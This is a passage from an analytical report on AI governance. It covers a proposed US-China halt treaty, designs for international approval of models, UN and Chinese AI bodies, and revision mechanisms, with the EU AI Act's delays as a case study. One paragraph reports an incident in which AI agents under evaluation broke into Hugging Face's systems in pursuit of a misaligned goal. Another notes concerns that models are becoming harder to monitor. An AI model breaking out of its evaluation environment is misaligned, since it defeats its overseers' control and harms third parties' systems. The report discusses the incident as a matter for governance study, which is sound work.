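The draft is more adaptive in its details. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could immediately change a threshold for 30 days. A review conference would meet every three years, more often than under the NPT. But both governments would have to agree to keep an emergency limit beyond 30 days. Suppose one refused for three years while the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, the rate the draft's authors assume if research continues. A permitted run of 10²⁴ FLOP could then do what had once taken 2.7 × 10²⁵. The research ban is meant to prevent this, but it is the hardest part to verify.

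Leaving the treaty would be much harder than leaving the NPT. A country would have to give a year's notice and, in that time, hand over or disable its chip factories and every cluster larger than 16 H100s. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could sabotage or bomb its facilities. Members that can neither vote nor safely leave have little way to correct a bad rule. Giving them some votes on the council would be a better safeguard than making it easier to leave, because an easy exit would defeat the treaty's purpose, as North Korea showed with the NPT.

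Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. They admit that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist, and sketch a gradual route towards it. The United States and China would begin with joint declarations and monitoring, then notify each other of large training runs, and accept binding limits only after testing ways to verify them. This fits Scott's advice to take small steps much better than adopting the full treaty at once.

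### Whether rivals would stop together

Carlsmith thinks many people may be too pessimistic in assuming that the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing regardless of what the other does. In his example, a government sees a 50 per cent risk of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes.

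Suppose, for illustration, that this government values a world that it leads at 100, a world that its rival leads at 40, a shared world at 70, and extinction at zero. If its rival holds back, racing is worth 50 (0.5 × 100) and holding back is worth 63 (0.9 × 70), so it should hold back too. If its rival races, holding back is worth only 16 (0.4 × 40), so it should race and hope to be first. Mutual racing and mutual restraint are therefore both stable, and each government's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

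The result changes if the government thinks the danger is small. With a 5 per cent risk of extinction from racing and 1 per cent from holding back, racing alone is worth 95 and holding back about 69. The government will then race even if it is certain that its rival won't. A treaty therefore depends heavily on whether leaders in both countries believe that superintelligence is dangerous. Better inspections can build trust between governments that already want to stop, but they can't persuade other governments to want the same.

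### The green-lighting problem

For a halt to end, someone must decide when a restrained project is safe enough to go ahead, which Carlsmith calls green-lighting. A neutral regulator can do this within one country, but rival states have no regulator that both would trust with their secrets. If an American developer sent its safety case to an international agency with Chinese staff, American officials would assume that the secrets in it would reach Beijing at once. Chinese officials would fear the same kind of leak to Washington if a Chinese developer sent its safety case to an agency with American staff.

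The fear of leaks is reasonable. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave the Soviet Union details of the first plutonium bomb before the war ended. In AI, a leak would also weaken the halt, because a secret project could use the stolen methods to get more out of whatever chips it had.

This pushes governments towards extreme solutions. They can stop everyone and decide later about restarting. The draft treaty mostly does this. It suggests conditions for lifting the halt, such as a years-long record of success in safety research, but either council member could keep saying they had not been met. Governments can also pool their secrets in one project, which would require the leading country to give up its lead. Or one coalition can approve its own models and forbid everyone else's, which concentrates power even more.

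Carlsmith doubts that a treaty with no serious plan for approving projects would attract enough support. He would prefer approval in stages, with standards that take account of the cost of delay and of how quickly unapproved projects are catching up. The draft treaty has something like this for smaller models. American and Chinese inspectors would examine the code and data for medium-sized training runs, which could use only methods on an approved list. This works because approved methods contain few secrets worth stealing, while a frontier model would contain many.

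Nuclear inspectors worked on a similar problem between 1996 and 2002, when the United States, Russia and the IAEA tried to design a way to check plutonium from dismantled weapons without revealing how the weapons worked. An instrument would measure a sealed container and show inspectors only a green or a red light, depending on whether the container held more than an agreed amount of plutonium. The system never came into routine use, but the engineers showed that inspectors can learn the result of a measurement without seeing the underlying data.

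Part of an AI approval could work the same way. A sealed computer in a jointly guarded building could check whether a training run had stayed within its limit, or whether a model had failed an agreed test of dangerous abilities. It would return only a yes or no. But the safety of a new kind of model is open to argument, and a skilled reviewer usually needs to see the details to find the flaw. Sealed checks could therefore support a narrow international veto but not replace a full domestic safety review.

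### One joint project

The committee behind the Baruch Plan did not trust inspection, so it wanted a single authority to do the dangerous work. Some AI proposals follow the same reasoning. In 2023 Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a multinational consortium that would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a more nationalist version, a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first.

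An international project to build superintelligence would resemble the Manhattan Project more closely than CERN, the physics laboratory that supporters often compare it to. Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954. Each member has one vote on CERN's council, and a member can leave without frightening the others, as Spain did in 1969 before returning in 1983. But CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results public. A superintelligence project would have enormous military value and would probably keep its most important results secret.

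Britain's experience in the Manhattan Project is a warning to any junior partner. Britain shared its early research and sent scientists to Los Alamos, and the wartime leaders agreed that Britain and the United States would cooperate. But in 1946 Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets. Britain then built its own bomb, relying partly on what its scientists remembered, and tested it in 1952.

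A joint AI project would have the same problem. Its charter might give every member a vote, but the country with the data centres could seize the model. The 1946 committee proposed spreading nuclear plants across several countries, so that no state could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its own soil. Spreading copies of a model would also prevent a monopoly, but it would give every host the chance to steal a complete system. A member that left would take its scientists' knowledge with it, so the others would have good reason to make leaving difficult.

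Merging national projects would end the race among the members and their need to keep secrets from one another. But the merged project would still judge its own safety, as a national one would, and its managers might be reluctant to stop. The Manhattan Project started out of fear of a German bomb, but it continued after American intelligence found that Germany was nowhere near having one. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left for reasons of conscience. A joint project would therefore need a separate safety body whose members' careers did not depend on the project, and few such people would have the necessary expertise.

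### A network of national institutes

Governments could instead keep approval at the national level and share as much as they safely can. Civil aviation works roughly like this. An international organization sets minimum standards, each country certifies its own aircraft, and other regulators usually accept the result but can refuse. China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after its second crash, in March 2019, and European regulators followed a day later. The American regulator, which had certified the aircraft, was the last major authority to act.

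An AI network could provide the same kind of correction. If one country's institute approved a model and another's found that it helped with cyberattacks, the second country could restrict the model and publish its reasons. Developers would have to show their most sensitive methods only to their own government. Because foreign institutes could test the finished model through ordinary access, the network would also partly avoid the green-lighting problem.

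A network of national institutes is best suited to spotting flaws in released models and developing better tests, but it can't verify a halt in AI development. Grounding an aircraft protects passengers in the country that grounds it, but refusing a foreign model doesn't protect anyone from an accident in the laboratory that built it. A national institute's approval also wouldn't convince a rival that suspected the institute of working for its own side.

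| Design | Who would hold power | Who would approve a frontier model | How a member could leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt treaty | The United States and China, each with a veto | Nobody, until both agree to lift the ban | With a year's notice, after giving up its large chip clusters |
| Joint project | The member states on paper, and the host country in a crisis | The project's own management | By withdrawing its money and staff, though the others may try to stop it using what it knows |
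| Network of institutes | National governments, especially those with the best-funded institutes | Each government, for its own developers | By no longer taking part |

The easier it is for members to leave an international body, the less it can prevent. That is a good reason to choose the design according to the danger, using a loose network for learning about models and a stricter agreement for the few activities that every major power wants to stop. The two could coexist, as the IAEA and ordinary scientific exchange do.

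### The bodies that exist in late 2026

No international body can yet approve or stop an AI model. The closest thing to a testing network is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which nine countries and the European Union formed in 2024. Its founders included the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, but not China. Its members have run joint tests to learn why different laboratories get different results from the same model. In late 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes the work accurately, since the members share methods and each decides for itself what to do about the results.

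The UN has concentrated on evidence. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains its design in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The panel reports every year without government approval and can publish shorter briefs in between. The UN's climate reports take six or seven years, and governments approve their summaries.

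That makes the panel faster but gives governments less reason to feel bound by its findings. Developing countries had wanted a loose link between governments and the panel, but richer countries firmly opposed it. Negotiators could not agree on detailed rules, so the founding resolution does not explain how the panel should set its procedures. Oweke also questions whether the panel can stay independent of the industry, since four panel members work mainly for large American technology companies.

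The panel has worked quickly, first meeting in March 2026 and releasing a preliminary report on 1 July. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that governments need solid evidence to make good rules but may not get it in time. In September it published a brief on an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) explains that the agents had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it found that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control more capable agents.

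The panel may have more influence than its lack of formal power suggests. If governments race partly because they disagree about the danger, an account of a real incident by experts from every region could change more minds than a treaty clause. To have that effect, the panel will need to keep the trust of both the US and Chinese governments.

The UN also held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. About 1,500 delegates were due to attend, according to National Business Daily, a Chinese newspaper. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that participants wanted to move from abstract ethics to concrete measures, but the results were mostly general calls for cooperation. The next dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language service.

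China has meanwhile founded its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries agreed to establish at a signing in Shanghai on 16 July. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. The United States is not a member. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (Xinhua, 2026) quotes President Xi Jinping calling it an answer to the call of the Global South. Its stated aim is to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", which would suit a body that shares technology and training better than one that inspects data centres.

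Forum shopping is therefore already possible. A government that dislikes the testing network's advice can turn to the Shanghai body, and one that dislikes both can wait for the UN. Cihon and colleagues suggest watching whether such bodies contradict one another, whether they coordinate, and whether anyone fills the gaps. Guterres attended the signing in Shanghai, which is slight evidence of coordination. The largest gap is between the United States and China. Each belongs to a group the other has not joined, and a treaty to halt superintelligence would need both countries.

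The Hugging Face incident suggests a more modest start, with governments reporting escaped models to one another. The panel warned that a local failure of AI agents could spread across borders, and a government can report that a model has escaped without revealing how the model works. At the dialogue in May, the governments could agree on a common form for such reports and a contact point in each country, and change or abandon either one later if it did not help.

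## Building in revision and spotting failure early

Governments often promise to revise a rule if it turns out badly, but the officials who wrote it soon have other work, and companies that have adapted to it may prefer to keep it. A central regime therefore needs procedures that force it to review its rules and that alert the people in charge to failures. Most of these procedures are much older than AI, so there is some evidence on how well they work.

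### Making someone look again

A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. It guards against permanent mistakes, because a bad rule lapses if nobody can justify it. When sunset clauses fail, it is usually because legislators renew the rules as a matter of routine. When Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in 2001, it set 16 of the new surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent and extended the other two. Congress kept renewing one of those two, which the government was secretly using to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Edward Snowden, an intelligence contractor, revealed this in 2013, and when the power next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress replaced it with a narrower one. The expiry dates gave legislators chances to narrow the power, but they did not do so until the public knew how officials were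 using it.

About three dozen American states passed sunset laws between 1976 and the early 1980s, which closed agencies automatically unless legislators renewed them. About a dozen of those states had dropped or suspended the laws by 1990, largely because the reviews were so much work. An AI law should probably use sunset clauses only for its strongest powers, such as emergency suspensions.

Under a scheduled review, the rule stays in force but officials must re-examine it. If the review happens, it should catch a measure that no longer tracks the harm. The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits on common pollutants every five years. The EPA set a limit for lead in 1978 and did not change it until 2008, when it cut the limit by 90%. It acted because a Missouri environmental group had sued and a court had imposed a deadline. Officials can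 also control a review by choosing who takes part. In 2018 the EPA dismissed a panel of outside specialists who were helping to review the limit for fine particles, and in 2020 it kept the limit unchanged. The specialists met anyway and recommended a lower limit, which a later administration adopted in 2024.

Some limits go out of date faster than a legislature can revise them. A delegated power lets an office change a technical number without a new law, much as the parties to the Montreal Protocol can adjust their schedules. Charles Sabel and David Victor base their argument about climate policy on that treaty, according to Diplomatic Courier. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission such a power over its compute threshold. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, a change takes effect unless the Parliament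 or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by three months.

The delegated power to change the threshold helps only if the Commission uses it, and as of April 2026 the Commission had not committed to doing so. The power lasts until August 2029 and then continues for another five years unless the Parliament or the Council objects at least three months beforehand. The Commission has to report on the power by about November 2028, which would be a good time to ask why the threshold had or hadn't changed.

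Testing a programme on a small scale first avoids the mistake that Soviet and Tanzanian officials made. Trials work best if the people who will run the final programme also run the trial. In Kenya, Tessa Bold and colleagues tested a scheme to hire extra teachers on short contracts. Pupils' scores rose where a charity ran the scheme but not where the government did, so the charity's results alone would have misled anyone planning a national programme.

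The AI Act provides for "sandboxes", in which companies try out AI systems under official supervision. Each EU country should have at least one by August 2027. Sandboxes mainly test companies' products, but Scott's advice to take small steps calls for testing the regulator's rules too. The Commission is doing this on a small scale with a draft form for assessing how an AI system affects people's fundamental rights. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked organizations to volunteer by 4 December to try the form, a year before these assessments become mandatory.

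### Getting bad news to the people in charge

Incident reports address the problem of silenced feedback. NASA's collection of near-miss reports shows that they can help make a dangerous technology safer, but someone has to read them and act. American car makers must send data on deaths, injuries and complaints to the road safety regulator. In 2007 a senior official there proposed investigating why airbags had failed in some General Motors cars, but colleagues decided there was no clear pattern. The company recalled the cars in 2014 because a faulty ignition switch could turn off both the engine and the airbags. A compensation fund linked the switch to 124 deaths. Government auditors later found that one employee did the first screening of the hundreds of public complaints that arrived each day.

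Whistleblowers can report what a company leaves out. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17 per cent of them, while the financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, revealed only 7 per cent. In health care, where an employee who exposes a fraud against the government can receive part of the money recovered, employees revealed 41 per cent of the cases, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. This suggests that rewards matter as well as protection from dismissal, though health care also differs from other industries in other ways.

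Regulators can ignore whistleblowers as easily as they ignore reports. The SEC received six substantial complaints about Bernard Madoff's investment business between 1992 and 2008 and never uncovered the fraud. An AI regulator could reduce this risk by answering every serious warning in writing within a fixed time and letting an outside inspector see the warnings it rejected.

Outside audits help because a company's own staff may gain little by finding a fault. The Gujarat experiment showed that these audits work much better when the regulator assigns and pays the auditors. The EU, however, relies heavily on what developers declare. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute use and test results.

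An appeal can reverse a particular mistake and expose a bad rule. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces much of the Act, can fine companies under the new rules, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase those fines. As with licences, though, companies have far more reason to appeal than the public does. The lead case shows how useful it is for outsiders to be able to take an agency to court when it fails to act.

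Outsiders can also complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration but cannot force the Commission to change anything. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained in July 2025 because it wanted the Commission to make the private bodies that write AI standards more open (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). Sixteen months later, the European Ombudsman (2026) found no maladministration. Two days after that decision, she still called for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Her call was useful, but it came after the Commission's original deadlines for the standards had passed.

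### Experimentalist governance

Charles Sabel, a law professor at Columbia University, and Jonathan Zeitlin, of the University of Amsterdam, describe a system that combines many of these devices. Sabel and Zeitlin (2011), in *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance*, call it experimentalism. It works as a cycle:

1. Central and local bodies, together with the groups affected, agree on broad goals and provisional ways to measure progress.
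2. Local bodies choose their own means of reaching the goals.
3. In return for this freedom, they report their results, and others who tried different methods review them.
4. The participants revise the goals, the measures and the procedures in the light of what they have learned, and the cycle starts again.

The central body therefore doesn't need to know the best method in advance, which answers part of Hayek's objection. A later chapter, *Experimentalist governance* (2012), argues that conventional command-and-control regulation can no longer handle the growing volatility and uncertainty in many fields.

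Tuna fishing in the eastern Pacific is an example. Tuna there often swim beneath dolphins, so crews used to surround the dolphins with nets and kill many of them. In 1992 the fishing countries agreed to limit the number of dolphins each large boat could kill. They put an observer on each boat, reviewed the records and let captains work out how to free the animals. Deaths fell from more than 130,000 in 1986 to fewer than 4,000 in 1993. Most of the drop came before the agreement, partly because American canners had already refused to buy tuna caught this way. The threat of losing that market also gave the countries a strong reason to cooperate.

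Research funding provides some evidence too. ARPA-E, an American agency that funds risky energy research, revises its projects' goals as results come in and can end projects that keep missing them. Ditta, writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, quotes a finding that ARPA-E projects led to patents more often than other Department of Energy research, and to publications just as often. But ARPA-E may choose ideas that are easier to patent, and a failed battery project rarely hurts anyone.

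In *Reflections on experimentalist governance*, Fossum (2012) considers this approach useful for understanding policy in diverse political systems and examines how it relates to hierarchical government. That relation matters for AI because a developer or evaluator has little reason to report bad results unless a higher authority can punish it for withholding them.

For frontier models, the shared goal could be that no released model significantly helps anyone make a biological weapon. Evaluators would choose their own tests, and the regulator would revise its minimum test based on the results. This freedom to experiment shouldn't extend to releasing models, because society can't rely on trial and error when a release could be catastrophic.

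### The EU AI Act's missing standards

In *New Architecture of Experimentalist Governance*, Sabel and Zeitlin see this pattern of framework goals and revision across EU rule-making. The AI Act follows it only in part. Legislators set broad requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as managing risks and keeping records, and left the technical detail to two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. A company can comply in other ways, but it is presumed to meet the law only if it follows an official "harmonised" standard, so most companies were waiting for these standards.

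The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were due to start in stages. In July 2026 legislators changed several of the start dates through an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, with two new bans from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement a year later | Unchanged |
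| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records that the standards bodies missed both that deadline and the extended deadline of August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

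The deadline was never realistic. A European standard takes six years on average, and the Commission hopes to reduce this to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The Commission had allowed less than two years for the AI standards. At the average pace, the standards it requested in May 2023 would arrive in May 2029, after even the latest of the new dates.

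The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025. It wanted the high-risk rules to begin once it had confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, or on the new dates at the latest. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* objected that companies wouldn't know when their duties would start. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June, and Cooley, a law firm, gives 29 June as the date of final adoption. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the rules for high-risk uses were originally due to begin.

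Legislators chose fixed dates over the Commission's flexible ones. This gives companies certainty but keeps a weakness of the original design, because the dates don't depend on when the standards are ready. If the standards are late again, either the Commission will have to write its own specifications, which EU law allows as a back-up, or legislators will have to pass another delay.

The delay also has a lasting effect. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin can stay outside them until its design changes significantly. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 will therefore be exempt from duties that would have applied from the start under the original timetable. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 regardless, but most private systems have no such deadline.

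As of December 2026, the Act is only partly in operation. The rules most relevant to frontier models were not postponed, and EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that national authorities began enforcing the Act alongside the Commission in August. Uuk, who writes for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for strict AI rules, says the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, where these affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The amendment's bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent, began to apply on 2 December.

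### Brittleness, correction or pressure

The delay has three plausible explanations, and there is evidence for each.

It looks brittle because thousands of companies depended on two private bodies that the Commission could not hurry. Changing one date took a new law and eight months. Many national governments still had not set up the authorities that were supposed to enforce the rules.

The amendment looks like healthy correction because the European Parliament and Council said openly that they were acting because standards and authorities were late, and they acted before companies had to comply with rules they could not yet follow. They also tightened the Act in response to a new harm by adding the bans on sexual images. The amendment gives the AI Office detailed powers to inspect companies and impose daily penalties.

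The proposals look like a response to industry pressure because companies and the American government had pushed hard for weaker rules. Verdict (2025) cites campaign groups' estimate that big technology companies had spent more than €151 million on lobbying in Brussels that year, though that sum covers much more than the AI Act. The chief executives of 46 large European companies sent a letter, and President Trump threatened tariffs over EU digital rules. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, which campaigns for financial reform, told Euronews (2025) that the proposals would let a biased model deny someone a loan without their knowledge.

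The delay seems to have been a necessary correction to a brittle design. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) argued that companies could not realistically comply without standards, guidance and authorities. DIGITALEUROPE is a technology trade association with an obvious interest in saying so, but all three were late. Missing standards are a weaker explanation for some of the other changes. Legislators moved machinery out of most of the Act and into separate rules, simplified registration for some systems, and weakened the duty to make staff competent in AI. Each change may have had a good reason, but it would have needed justifying even if the standards had arrived on time.

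Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" because they postponed the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems without removing them. If so, companies will repeat their complaints as December 2027 approaches.

What happens next will help show which explanation is best:

- If the standards arrive during 2027 and the rules start on time, the delay was mainly a correction.
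- If the standards are late again and legislators can only postpone the rules, the design is still brittle.
- If the standards arrive but governments delay or narrow the rules anyway, industry pressure becomes the likeliest explanation.

Minutes from the standards committees could also help outsiders tell whether members were struggling with hard technical questions or deliberately stalling. But Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman questions Commission’s lack of transparency* reports that the standards bodies do not have to publish the minutes of their meetings with the Commission.

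### When easy revision becomes easy weakening

Whenever legislators can improve a rule, they can also weaken it. Suppose that each time a good rule comes up for renewal, there is a 10 per cent chance that legislators let it lapse for a bad reason, such as an unrelated budget fight. The chance that it lapses within a decade is then about 41 per cent if it needs renewal every two years (1 − 0.9⁵), and 19 per cent if it needs renewal every five years (1 − 0.9²).

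Moving quickly makes this worse if critics have no time to respond. In 2025 the Commission used a separate omnibus proposal to reduce companies' environmental and human rights duties. ClientEarth, an environmental law group that had complained about the process, reports that the European Ombudsman found maladministration that November and that the Commission later admitted failures of transparency.

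One remedy is to forbid regulators from weakening their rules, but a strict ban would be a mistake for AI. Regulators still know so little that some of their first rules will turn out to be useless or harmful, and they must be able to withdraw them. America has such a ban for household appliances, under a 1987 law that prevents the Department of Energy from relaxing its efficiency standards. When the department tried to weaken a new standard for air conditioners in 2002, a federal appeals court stopped it.

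Officials should have to publish the same evidence to loosen a rule as to tighten it. Any exemption could expire after two years unless someone showed that it had done no harm. Legislators should also vote on urgent delays separately from permanent exemptions. DIGITALEUROPE (2026) proposed this split for the AI Act to gain time for deeper reform. The split would also have helped the Act's defenders, because nobody could have used the missing standards to rush the other changes through.

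### Warning signs an outsider can check

Journalists, researchers and members of parliament can look for signs of failure without inside access to the regulator. Because no sign is conclusive, they need to check each one for an innocent explanation.

| Warning sign | What to check | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance improves while incidents do not fall | Compare audit pass rates with serious incidents per million users, counted by someone other than the companies | People have become better at finding and reporting incidents |
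| Critics lose access | Count the evaluators without company contracts who tested models before release, this year and last | Tests moved to a secure site that still admits critics |
| Exemptions multiply | Work out what share of the systems in use is exempt, and how many exemptions have an end date | The rule originally covered many harmless systems |
| A limit stays fixed while technology moves | Find the smallest model that now matches one the limit was meant to catch, and see whether the limit still covers it | Officials reviewed the limit and published a good reason to keep it |
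| No rule is ever withdrawn | List every rule that officials repealed or replaced after a review | The regime is too new for its first reviews |

The first sign is the easiest to misread because a better search can uncover more cases, as it did with smallpox in India. An outsider should therefore focus on harms that are hard to hide, such as a shutdown at a hospital, and track them for several years.

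The EU already shows two of these signs to some degree. Its compute threshold has stayed fixed while training has become much more efficient. Exemptions have also grown, and every high-risk system that reaches the market before the new deadlines will add to them. The EU does better on the last sign, since it rewrote parts of the Act within two years.

Frequent rule changes are reassuring only if they don't all favour the same people. An outsider can list each change, note whether it made the rules stricter or looser, and check whether officials published evidence for it beforehand. If nearly every change loosens the rules and follows a lobbying campaign, with no new finding about risk, companies are probably using the revision process to weaken the regime. A regulator that only tightens the rules, and never admits that a change was unnecessary, has probably stopped looking for its own mistakes.
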